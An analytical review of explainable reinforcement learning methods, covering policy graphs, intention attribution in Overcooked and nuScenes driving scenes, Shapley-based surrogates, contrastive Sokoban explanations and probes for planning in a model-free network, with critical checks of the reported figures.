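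There are five kitchens. Simple is a cramped room with one pot, where the cooks get in each other's way. Random 1 and Random 3 have narrow corridors that a cook can block. In Unident_s, the cooks are in separate areas, each with everything needed for soup. In Random 0, the cooks are also separated, but the left cook has to pass onions and dishes over the counter to the right cook, so neither can make soup alone.

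Domènech i Vila and colleagues trained a pair of agents for each kitchen with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. Ten variables describe a state: what the cook is holding, what its partner is holding, the state of the pot, the next move on the quickest route to each of six kinds of object, and the compass direction of the partner. These allow 37,324,800 combinations, far more than the 1,500 recorded episodes could cover. If the surrogate reaches a combination missing from the graph, it uses one that differs in a single variable. If the graph has no such combination, the surrogate acts at random.

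A greedy surrogate always takes the agent's most common action in the node, while a stochastic one picks each action as often as the agent did. In Simple and Unident_s, the greedy surrogates consistently earned more than the original agents. One node, where the agent is holding a dish and facing the onions, suggests how this can happen. The agent moves right 80% of the time and tries to pick up an onion the other 20%, which has no effect because its hands are full. A greedy surrogate always moves right, so it performs better but describes the original less accurately, because it leaves out the failed attempts.

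In Random 1, the greedy surrogates stopped working, while the stochastic ones earned almost as much reward as the originals. This is probably because a greedy surrogate repeats the same action whenever the description is the same, which can leave it permanently stuck in a corridor. Domènech i Vila and colleagues recommend stochastic graphs for explanations.

A policy graph can give poor answers even when the surrogate built from it passes. In one example, a cook is holding a dish while the pot cooks, and the user asks why it did not go up. The program returns a nearby state in which the cook does go up. Domènech i Vila and colleagues point out that the nearest soup is above the cook in that state, so a person may conclude that the cook was heading for the soup. But the two states differ in four variables (the directions of the dishes, the pot, the serving area and the soup), and the graph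 does not identify the soup's direction as the reason. They concede that the output is arguably not an explanation, only information that could help someone produce one.

### Entropy and the reward difference

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built their work on intentions on top of these graphs, and they needed a way to choose between descriptions before asking what an agent wants. They use three measures. Action entropy is the uncertainty about what the agent does in a node s, in bits:

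H_a(s) = −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s), summed over the actions a

World entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next node s′ once the action is known, averaged over the actions:

H_w(s) = −Σ P(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ P(s′ | s, a)

Action entropy and world entropy add up to the total uncertainty about what happens next. For the cook with the dish, the 80/20 split gives an action entropy of 0.72 bits. If each of the two actions had only one possible next node, the world entropy would be 0. Each entropy for a whole graph is the average over its nodes, weighted by how often each node occurs. Adding predicates usually lowers action entropy, because each node then contains more information about the agent's situation, and raises world entropy, because there are more nodes to end up in.

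The third measure compares the agent with a stochastic surrogate over episodes of T steps:

ΔR(T) = E[agent's total reward] − E[surrogate's total reward]

Besides the PPO pairs, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested a pair in which one agent imitates recorded human play. The other, the human-collaborating agent, learned to work with it through PPO. As a baseline, they paired a PPO agent with one that acts at random. They tried four descriptions of the state. The table shows the results for the human-collaborating agent in two kitchens.

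| Description | Simple: H_a | Simple: H_w | Simple: ΔR | Random 0: H_a | Random 0: H_w | Random 0: ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: own hands, pot, routes to objects | 1.46 | 0.52 | −60.96 | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| 2: adds what the partner holds | 1.41 | 0.74 | −34.66 | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
| 3: adds where the partner is | 1.38 | 0.72 | −25.26 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 4: adds both | 1.31 | 0.90 | −7.36 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 8.61 |

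The signs in the table are the opposite of what the formula gives. In Random 0, the original pair earns 107.99 and the listed difference is −107.99. This must mean that the surrogate's pair earned nothing and that the table shows the surrogate's reward minus the agent's. On that reading, the surrogate's pair in Simple earns 24% less than the original pair's 251.26 points with the first description, and only 3% less with the fourth.

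In Random 0, the rebuilt agent earns full reward when the state description includes the partner's position, and no reward when it includes only what the partner holds. Description 2 has the lower action entropy of the two, so choosing between them by entropy would have selected the graph that cannot make soup. Description 4's surplus of 8.61 over the original agent is not a good sign either, because Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that a surrogate that outperforms its agent has probably captured a different policy.

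Every difference printed for the PPO agents is a whole percentage of the pair's reward (5, 4, 2 and 1% in Simple). The differences therefore seem to come from rounded ratios, so small gaps between them mean little.

### A traffic light that entropy gets wrong

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues constructed a small example to show why entropy can be misleading. A traffic light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. The agent can go up, left, down or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red brings a penalty, and all other cases bring neither. The agent follows an optimal policy in which it always goes left on yellow and up on green, and on red picks left, down or right with equal probability.

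If a description can separate only one colour from the other two, a surrogate has to treat those two alike.

| Light | Agent | Surrogate that can tell green | Surrogate that can tell red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (50%) | left | left 68%, down 16%, right 16% | left 91%, up 9% |
| Red (45%) | left, down or right, a third each | left 68%, down 16%, right 16% | left, down or right, a third each |
| Green (5%) | up | up | left 91%, up 9% |

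The surrogate that separates green from the other lights gets the same reward as the agent, while the one that separates red misses ten of every eleven green lights. Action entropy, where lower is better, ranks them in the wrong order. With green separate, the merged node has an entropy of 1.216 bits and occurs 95% of the time, which gives 1.15 bits overall. With red separate, the total is 0.45 × 1.585 + 0.55 × 0.439 = 0.95 bits. (The paper prints 0.89 and 0.71, which don't fit these percentages but have the same order.) The ranking is wrong because action entropy gives more weight to the agent's behaviour at red and yellow, which are common but don't affect the reward, than to its behaviour at green, which is rare but determines the reward.

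The reward difference is correct in this case only as a measure of performance. The surrogate that can distinguish green from the other colors gets a perfect score of 0, even though it behaves differently from the agent at every red and yellow light, which is 95% of the time.

### Counting matching actions

Another way to compare surrogates is to ignore reward and count how often each one picks the agent's action. In the traffic light example, the wrong description also scores higher on this measure. If both surrogates sample their actions from the probabilities in the table, the one that detects green matches the agent 54% of the time and the one that detects red matches it 61% of the time.

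The same conflict arises in recent work on trained agents. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends a 2025 method called SILVER to Atari games. A network first compresses the screen to 16 numbers. For each state, the method computes the Shapley value of every number, which is the average change in the agent's output when that number is added to the input, taken over every order in which the numbers can be added. It then sorts these lists of Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions and picks one borderline state for each pair of clusters. The original SILVER inferred the right action for each borderline state from the clusters, which works for two actions but becomes ambiguous with more. Qian and Zhao instead label each borderline state with the action the agent chooses there, then fit a decision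 tree or a regression formula to the labeled states.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a logistic regression surrogate chose the same action as a PPO agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In *Road Runner*, a decision tree surrogate matched a DQN agent in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the agent. These surrogates had few training examples. For example, the nine actions in *Ms. Pac-Man* form 36 pairs, and each pair gives one borderline state.

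The follow-up, *ReShap* by Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), drops the borderline states and trains the surrogate on every state from 1,000 episodes. The conflict remained. In LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to set a craft down between two flags, the results for a DQN agent were:

| Surrogate | Same action as the agent | Reward, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
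| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

One cause is that mistakes compound. The fidelity score covers only states the agent visited, but after one wrong move the surrogate may soon be in states the agent never reached. Where the mistakes fall also matters, as with the green light. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to deploy the surrogate, but a formula that lands nearly twice as well as the agent is a poor explanation of the agent, because it follows a different policy.

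High scores can also be uninformative. Qian and colleagues trained a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent with another algorithm, A2C, and it chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Its tree is a single leaf labelled "action 8", which matches the agent perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly set the result aside for this reason.

The published trees stop after three levels to stay readable, but the fidelity and reward figures are for the full trees, so the short trees have no reported scores. In the Atari games, the tree's conditions are also statements like "feature 13 is above 0.81", and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. *ReShap* reports a study in which 50 people worked out the tree's action, not the agent's, in four states. The *ReShap* tree starts by testing feature 13, but the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features the earlier paper's tree tests. The participants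 therefore appear to have read a different tree from the one with the reported scores.

### Equal behaviour, different reasons

A surrogate could match its agent in both reward and actions and still act for different reasons, like the lookup table that copies the delivery robot.

Reward is the weaker evidence of the two. In Simple, the surrogates of the random agent came within one point of the original's reward with all four descriptions, even though there were no reasons to capture. The agent's randomness shows in its action entropy of about 2.56 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six equally likely actions. The two agents in Overcooked also share their reward. In Unident_s, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the human-collaborating agent had not learned properly and that its partner did all the work. The surrogates' pairs earned only 11 to 14 points less than the original 102,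 because a capable partner keeps earning regardless of what the surrogate does.

Matching actions rule out more, but they cannot separate facts that occur together. In Random 0, adding the partner's compass direction turned a useless surrogate into a successful one, and Domènech i Vila and colleagues also found that agents there need this predicate. The agent may be watching its partner, or the predicate may help mainly by revealing the cook's own position, since the direction depends on where both cooks stand and no other predicate gives that position outright. Both explanations predict the same improvement in the surrogate.

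A failed surrogate is more informative than a successful one, though it also needs careful interpretation. When one surrogate dropped the pole, its failure revealed a missing predicate that had not been apparent from the sentences. A surrogate can also fail because the recordings were too short, and Domènech i Vila and colleagues suspect that many states in Random 3 were still unexplored when they built the graph.

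Testing whether the cook responds to its partner requires moving the partner while keeping the rest of the kitchen fixed, then checking whether the original network chooses a different action. The graph can suggest which states to try, but the test has to use the original network.

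## Attributing intentions to agents in a kitchen game and in traffic

The policy graphs described so far explain an action by facts about the present state, whereas people usually explain each other's actions by their purpose. A cook putting a pot of water on the hob will say that she is making pasta, not that the pot was full and the hob was free. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who use this example, designed intention-aware policy graphs to explain actions by their purpose. They build these graphs from the same recordings of states and actions as the earlier graphs, and need no access to the agent's network or reward function.

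Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take their model of a good answer from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who sorts people's explanations of intentional behaviour into three modes. A reason explanation gives the goal and how the action serves it ("she wants pasta, and the water has to boil first"). A causal history explanation gives the origin of the goal ("she grew up in Rome"). An enabling factor explanation gives what made success possible ("the hob is powerful"). About three in four explanations are reason explanations, and the method is designed mainly to supply these. The causal history of a trained agent's goals would include its reward function, which they leave aside.

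### Desires and intentions

In this method, a desire is a guess about what the agent is trying to do, which the person who wants the explanation must supply. Formally, it is a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a region of states and a_d is an action that would be desirable there. For the desire to deliver soup, S_d contains every state in which the cook is holding soup and facing the serving area, and a_d is "interact". The person can quickly check the guess using the graph, which records how often the agent is in S_d and how often it then performs a_d. Some of the agents in Overcooked never performed the action for at least one of the desires that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues guessed.

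Agents spend very little time in such regions, so desires alone would leave most behaviour unexplained. The intention value extends them backwards in time. I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from s, will reach S_d and perform a_d there:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path), summed over all paths from s to S_d

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities on its edges. Paths can loop forever, so the program works backwards. It gives each state in S_d an initial value of P(a_d | s). It multiplies this value by the probability of each transition into that state, passes the result to the state the transition came from, then repeats the step from there. It drops any contribution below a cut-off ε, usually 0.0001. Where a path runs back through S_d, the program counts only transitions in which the agent did something other than a_d. Otherwise it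 would count how many times the agent fulfils the desire, and the value could exceed 1.

In an invented two-step example, a cook starts in state s0, carrying soup. It reaches the serving area, s1, with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves the kitchen for good. In s1 it delivers the soup with probability 0.9, and the run ends. The intention to deliver is therefore 0.9 in s1, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in s0, and 0 outside the kitchen.

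Users may make too much of a small intention value, so they set a commitment threshold C. The method attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. In a later version of the work, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe C as the user's scepticism. Two measures then describe the result:

- Interpretability is the share of time that the agent spends in states where the method attributes an intention to it.
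- Reliability is the average intention value in those states, weighted by how often each occurs.

Every run in the example passes through s0 and then through either s1 or the exit, so the shares of time spent in s0, s1 and the exit are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Threshold C | States with an intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | s0 and s1 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.8 |
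| 0.8 | s1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A sceptical user gets fewer explanations, but those come true more often. Reliability can never be lower than the threshold C, because it is an average of values that all passed that threshold. A reliability of 80% at C = 0.5 should therefore be compared with 50%, not 0.

The cut-off ε affects what an intention value means. An agent that keeps cooking through a 400-step episode would eventually deliver soup from almost any state, so without the cut-off most of its intention values would be close to 1. In Simple, the cramped kitchen, the least detailed graph of the human-collaborating agent has a total entropy of about 2 bits per step. A typical path of seven steps then has a probability of about 1 in 15,000, which is below the cut-off. So the values mostly cover the next six or seven steps, except where the agent is unusually predictable. More detailed descriptions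 split the same behaviour into more paths, each less probable, and may lower the intention values for that reason alone.

### Asking what, how and why

Users can query the finished graph with three questions. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose intention value reaches the threshold in the current state. "How do you plan to do it?" returns a route, which the program builds by repeatedly moving to the successor state with the highest intention value, recording the action and the predicates that change, until the agent can fulfil the desire. Because this route is optimistic, a second version samples many routes from the graph and reports which succeed and which have an intention value that drops below the threshold.

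"Why would you take action a?" compares intention values before and after the action. For each attributed desire, the program computes the expected gain:

gain = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over the next states s′

If the gain is positive, the program answers that the action furthers the desire. If not, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the program also reports how likely the action is to raise the intention and how high the intention would then be. If neither number is acceptable for any desire, the program labels the action unintentional with respect to the listed desires.

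The gain measures how much better an action serves the goal than the agent's usual mix of actions in that state, so outside S_d the gains always average to zero over the actions that the agent usually takes. If the 0.8 in the example is the cook's own choice, it walks to the serving area 80% of the time and out of the door 20% of the time. Walking to the serving area then has a gain of 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18. If the cook instead always heads for the serving area, but its partner pushes it out of the door 20% of the time, the intention in s0 is still 0.72, and the gain from heading for the serving area is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.72 = 0. This second cook is more single-minded but has the smaller gain, because its intention value already assumes the action.

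This probably explains the strangest answer that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report. In Simple, the human-collaborating agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention to deliver soup is 0.82. When asked why the agent would interact with the pot, the program's answer is that interacting has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. The agent can't deliver the soup without first taking it out of the pot, so the action is essential to the goal. The gain is presumably tiny because the agent nearly always takes the soup at that point. A reader who took 0.01 as the strength of the reason would conclude that the agent had hardly any reason to act.

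The 2025 paper has a similar case with a more detailed description of the state. The agent is again holding a dish in front of finished soup, and its partner is to the southwest. The intention to deliver is only 0.505, and interacting raises it by 0.08. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute the low value to the partner, which is close enough to the dishes to pick one up. The partner often does this, gets stuck holding a dish it can't use, and stops cooking. The agent then abandons its delivery about half the time and leaves the soup to the partner. The user would have received no answer if the threshold had been 0.51 instead of 0.5.

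### Three desires in Overcooked

In the Overcooked experiments, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues guessed three desires: to deliver soup, to put an onion into an empty pot, and to add an onion to a pot that already contains some. They used a threshold of 0.5. The best result came from one of the PPO agents in Random 0, the kitchen where the cooks must pass things over a counter. The method could attribute an intention to this agent 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%.

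In the Simple layout, the two cooks in each pair divided the work, one mostly cooking and the other mostly delivering. Interpretability was only about 15% for the agents that deliver soup, because they seem idle most of the time. In the Random 0 layout, the left-hand cooks can't reach a pot or the serving area, so the three desires explained none of their actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires such as placing an onion on the counter.

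The agent that acts at random also had high reliability. The only states that pass the threshold are the few where random actions are likely to fulfil a desire soon, and the agent is in them less than 0.1% of the time. Reliability alone therefore can't distinguish a purposeful agent from a random one, so users also have to look at how often the agent is in states that pass the threshold. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot the two measures against each other for every threshold, and the random agent's curve encloses very little area. That is reasonable evidence that the trained agents' behaviour is organised around something close to the guessed desires.

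Interpretability depends on both the agent and the list of desires. According to the 2025 paper, adding desires has no drawback, since it increases interpretability without affecting reliability. But a new desire can never lower the interpretability score, and one that almost any action fulfils would raise it a great deal while explaining very little.

### Stretches without an intention

The low scores may be the most useful part of the method. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plotted the intentions of the human-collaborating agent over one run in Random 0 and looked at the stretches that the desires did not explain.

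Between steps 40 and 70, the agent had an intention to put an onion into each of the two pots, and then used one of them. It switched between the pots in no particular order, which wastes time because one pot could be cooking while the agent fills the other. Between steps 200 and 280, it had no intention. Both pots contained soup and the agent needed a dish, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. The 2025 paper reports that this agent spends 80% of its time in Random 0 waiting for its partner.

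From step 300 onwards, the agent stood next to the serving area holding soup but did not deliver it. An onion lay on the counter in front of it, and the agent alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning away. The graph did not contain this state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while holding soup. They do not report testing this causal explanation, which could be done by restoring the same state without the onion and checking whether the agent delivers the soup.

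### Drivers in Boston and Singapore

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to real traffic. It used 830 of the 1,000 scenes in *nuScenes* (2019), which were recorded from two cars in Boston and Singapore. Each scene is 20 seconds long, with two annotated frames per second. According to HPAI-BSC, the research group behind the method, the agents in the study were human drivers, although the study describes the car as autonomous.

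Eleven predicates describe each state. Five give the car's speed, its steering, its position relative to the lane, its progress along the road and what it will do at the next intersection. The other six record whether there is a stop or yield area, a crosswalk, a traffic light, a pedestrian, a two-wheeler or another relevant object ahead. The data have no labels for the driver's actions, so Montese and colleagues derived labels such as "brake" or "accelerate and turn right" from speed, acceleration and steering. The predicate for the next intersection may be a problem, because if its value comes from where the car went afterwards, the description already contains part of what the graph should predict.

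The desires fall into two groups. Safe desires include keeping to the lane, turning, changing lanes, and braking or stopping for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Unsafe desires include driving on past pedestrians, cyclists or stop signs. A desire can now have several suitable actions instead of one. With C = 0.5, the results were:

| Desire | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
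| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire at all | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Letting pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the driving is interpretable. Most of that portion comes from lane keeping, the only desire that the method attributes often. A car moving forward in its lane with no turn ahead can hardly avoid fulfilling this desire, because going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it. The time shares also describe an unusual sample, because the scenes in *nuScenes* were picked by hand for being interesting, for example because of dense traffic.

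The first three rows of the table also show, surprisingly, that the method attributes a safe intention in nearly every state in which it attributes an unsafe one. The shares for safe and unsafe intentions add up to 81.6%, but the method attributes at least one of the two only 75.7% of the time, so they overlap 5.9% of the time.

The stop-sign desires suggest how this can happen. The desires to obey and to ignore a stop sign have essentially the same region, a moving car near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light. Braking or stopping fulfils the first desire, and any other action fulfils the second. A driver who rolls on for half a second and then brakes for the sign therefore fulfils both in one lawful stop. In the daytime scenes, the method attributes the intention to ignore the sign 3.6% of the time and the intention to obey it 2.6% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the drivers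 were ignoring stop signs.

Both figures are zero at night. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision may be limited, that the sign labels may be wrong, or that the night scenes come from areas without stop signs. A moving car near a stop sign either brakes or doesn't, so under the definitions at least one of the two intentions has to reach 0.5. Neither ever does at night, so the night graph contains no moving car near a labelled stop sign, and the zeros reflect the data rather than night driving behaviour.

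The missing colour of the traffic lights is a more serious gap. The map in *nuScenes* records where the lights are but not whether they are red or green, and Montese and colleagues treated every light as red. They report that the car fulfils the desire to brake or stop at a light 83.6% of the time, and they attribute the rest mostly to green lights. (The paper gives the same 83.6% for crosswalks and stop signs, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) The figure covers only states in which the other predicates already make stopping likely, and a car that has slowed down near a light is probably about to stop, so the high figure doesn't show that the graph can do without the colour. When the driver stops because the light is red, no answer from this graph can include that reason.

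### A car that brakes without a listed reason

Montese and colleagues examine one scene in detail. The recorded car is moving into the middle-left lane when another car cuts in from the far left without signalling. The driver brakes almost to a halt, waits until the other car has paused, and then completes the lane change.

Before the incident, the graph gives the driver an intention of 0.993 to keep to the lane. When the car is nearly stationary on the lane divider, the answer to "what do you intend to do?" is to change lanes to the right, with an intention of 0.589. The best plan for that is to accelerate and turn right, but the driver brakes. The program's explanation for the braking is that it furthers a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of an expected increase of 0.008.

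A viewer can see that the driver braked to avoid the other car. The program could not give this reason because its list of desires did not include avoiding a collision. It gave an irrelevant reason with a tiny number attached, although by the method's own rules braking should probably have counted as unintentional. Montese and colleagues acknowledge that braking probably served a desire missing from the list, such as avoiding obstacles, and plan to add such desires. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) returns to the same scene and offers an example of a possible explanation, that the car stopped because of a high intention to avoid collisions. That explanation is surely right, but the program can give it only if the person writing the list already knows to include that desire.

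The scene also revealed an error in the data. As in the kitchen, Montese and colleagues found the fault through a mismatch between the plot and the recording. The driver began to move left soon after joining the main road, but the plotted intention to do so appeared only later. They traced the delay to a stretch of lane divider that is missing from the map.

### Reaching a goal and acting for its sake

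The program computes reliability from the same graph that produced the explanations, without checking them against new runs, so reliability does not measure how often the explanations are right. Even if new runs confirmed the figure, it would only show that the agent tends to reach the goal from certain states. A marble released at the rim of a bowl tends to reach the bottom, and this method would attribute to it a strong intention to get there. The random agent in Overcooked is a real example, since it reliably fulfils desires in a few states without pursuing any goal.

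The numbers also can't distinguish between two purposes that the same action serves. A cook that wants to deliver soup and a cook that wants to empty its hands at the serving area would both interact there while holding soup. The two desires have the same region and action, so every intention value, every gain and both measures would be identical.

Montese also points out that a high intention value may mean either that the agent is determined or that the goal is easy to reach, because the value multiplies the agent's choices by the behaviour of the world. She proposes the potential intention, the highest value that an agent could attain by choosing all its actions for the sake of the desire. The cook that sometimes chooses to walk out has a potential intention of 1 in s0, well above its actual 0.72. The cook whose partner pushes it out has a potential intention of 0.8, and its 0.72 is 90%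 of that. The proposal is work in progress. It would improve on the intention value by showing that the marble had no alternatives, but it would still not distinguish the two cooks at the serving area.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also expresses intentions as reaching a goal, and it defines what counts as "evidence of intentional behaviour" in a Markov decision process. Its model includes the transition probabilities of every action, even those the agent never takes, so it allows comparisons that recordings alone do not. "Evidence" is a more careful word than "intention" for the result of such a calculation.

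Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque agent is risky and may not be right from a formal perspective, and they add in the 2025 paper that not every agent has explicit intentions. They defend the practice on practical grounds, since people constantly attribute intentions to each other and to machines, usually after a few observations. With the graph, users must at least state their guess precisely and test it against many recorded runs. The group would judge an attribution, like any other act of communication, by whether it is "useful, reliable, and interpretable". An earlier preprint from the group, *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), likewise proposes understanding such systems as if they had beliefs, desires and intentions.

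This defence is convincing when intentions are used for prediction, but much weaker when they are used to assign responsibility. Someone who shares a kitchen with the agent wants to know where it will go next, and whether anything in the network represents soup hardly matters for that. Montese and colleagues, however, want to use intentions to judge whether a vehicle stays within the law and to assign accountability after an incident. An investigator who reads that a car had an 85% intention to ignore pedestrians will take this as the reason it drove on. In the study, the figure means that the car was moving at medium or high speed with a pedestrian somewhere ahead on the roadway, and that cars in similar states usually didn't brake.

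Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that policy graphs can't currently explain why an agent did not take the action a user expected, because such counterfactual questions need more than statistics. The nearest substitute is to ask why the agent would take each of the two actions and compare the answers. This fails if the agent rarely or never took the expected action in that state. Even when the recordings include both actions, the comparison can mislead. For example, drivers near a traffic light brake when it is red and accelerate when it is green. If the graph doesn't record the light's colour, everything that follows from a red light looks like a consequence of braking.

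The 2025 paper suggests that researchers with access to the environment could make the agent try the actions missing from the recordings and note what happens. This would give the probabilities of what follows when someone forces an action instead of observing it. The replies about consequences would then rest on experiments, like the answers to "what if" questions in the extended version of CAPS, and would have the same limit when used to explain why the agent acted.

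## Concepts supplied by a user and concepts found in the network: Sokoban

A program with a simulator of the task can answer "why not my way?" by trying the user's way, even if the agent never tried it. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to produce contrastive explanations. The user proposes an alternative plan, called the foil, and the program explains in the user's own concepts why the foil fails or is less efficient than the agent's plan. One of the test games was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Other researchers have since searched for concepts inside a neural network that plays Sokoban, so reasons can be drawn from either the game's rules or an agent that plays it.

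### Why not my plan?

The method needs a model of the task that takes a state and an action and returns the next state (or a failure) and the cost. Each concept is a statement such as "the switch is on", and a classifier learns from example states to detect it in raw data, such as screen images or the contents of the game's memory.

If the foil fails, the program finds the first action that fails and looks for a missing precondition, which is a concept that must be true for the action to work but is false in that state.

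1. It lists every concept that is absent from the failing state.
2. It samples other states by taking short random walks from states in the plan or the foil.
3. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, it crosses off the listed concepts that are absent there, because the action evidently doesn't need them.
4. When the sampling budget runs out, it reports a concept that is still on the list. If the list is empty, it reports that the user's vocabulary is too small.

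In an invented example, a push fails in a state where "switch on", "wall above" and "target to the left" are all absent. The program finds a state where the push works with the switch on and a wall above but no target to the left, so the missing target can't be the reason. It then finds a state where the push works without a wall above, which rules out the missing wall. The remaining explanation is that the push failed because the switch was not on.

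If the foil works but is more expensive, the program looks for concepts that put a lower limit on the cost of each step. For a set of concepts C and an action a, the limit is

cost limit(C, a) = the lowest cost of a in any state where every concept in C is true

The program estimates these limits from sampled states. It starts with one concept per step and adds more only as needed for the limits to total more than the cost of the original plan. The user then reads, for example, that pushing with the switch off costs at least 10.

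Classifiers make mistakes, and a concept may survive the search only because it is nearly always true. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each answer. Suppose the action works in a sampled state and a listed concept is present there. A real precondition had to be present, while any other concept is present only with its usual frequency p. If q is the probability so far that the concept is a precondition, Bayes' rule gives

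new q = q / (q + p(1 − q))

If q starts at 0.5, one such observation raises a concept's probability to 0.83 when the concept is true in 20% of states, but only to 0.503 when it is true in 99% of states. The full calculation also allows for classifier errors, and the program drops a concept once its probability falls below 0.01.

### Tests on two games

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key, the program explained four foils, such as walking left into the skull, and found the intended precondition each time. Its confidence was only about 0.5 for the three foils on one screen, and 0.86 for the fourth. A precondition like "no skull on the left" is true in most states, so seeing it again is weak evidence. The program still gave the right answer because it had eliminated every other concept, but the formula treats each concept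 separately, so eliminating the others doesn't raise the probability of the one that remains. Sreedharan and colleagues also wrote the ten concepts for each screen themselves and made sure they covered the failures.

The Sokoban tests were fairer in this respect, because 13 graduate students who did not know the research played the game and named the concepts. In one variant, pushing a box while a switch is off fails in one version and costs 10 instead of 1 in another. A second variant has pink cells from which a push costs 10. The students named 63 distinct concepts, and the tests used 50 of them along with their negations. The program again found the right concept each time, with a confidence above 0.99 for the costs. But there was only one foil per variant, and the calculations assumed that concepts were independent, although many of the students' concepts overlapped or described the same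 thing. Sampling also can't distinguish between two concepts that always occur together.

### A reason about the game

The search for a precondition uses only the model of the task, not the agent's policy. "The push failed because the switch was off" is therefore true no matter who is playing. In the Sokoban tests, the researchers produced both the plan and the foil by playing the game themselves, so there was no trained agent whose reasons the program could find.

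Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly over the same model that the program samples. Under that assumption, the fact that rules out the foil would also have led the agent to reject it. This holds even if the agent's model is wrong. If an agent plans with a learned model that wrongly treats a certain corridor as impassable, the method would correctly report that false belief. Where an agent's behaviour doesn't follow the model, they say that someone has to test the connection between the two separately, since the explanation could otherwise create undeserved trust. They also suggest a more modest use, explaining why one plan is better than another regardless of how the agent chose, which Miller would call a justification.

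In their user studies, which also concern the task, 19 of 20 students found being told which precondition was missing more useful than being told only that the action had failed. For explanations of costs, the main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the concepts, but the appendix reports 14, which would not be statistically significant at the paper's 5% level.

In another experiment, students had to solve the Sokoban variant with the switch. After each failed push, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. The 23 students who received the precondition needed 44 seconds on average, and the 25 who received a saliency map needed 134. The maps highlighted the switch but did not indicate that it had to be on. The result shows that people learn a rule faster when they are told it. None of the students had to predict or explain what an agent would do.

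### Reading a plan out of a network

Many agents are "model-free", meaning that their designers gave them no component for simulating the task. One is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Yet the DRC solves more Sokoban puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move, as if it were using the time to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of a plan inside the network.

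Their network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board and updates them three times, in steps called ticks, before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers would encode two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

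The correct labels come from letting the agent finish the level. To test the guess, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe is a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest sum. For comparison, they also trained control probes on the raw description of the board.

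Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of real "left" squares that it finds. A score of 1 is perfect. Averaging the scores they print for the five answers gives:

| Probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
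|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 3, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

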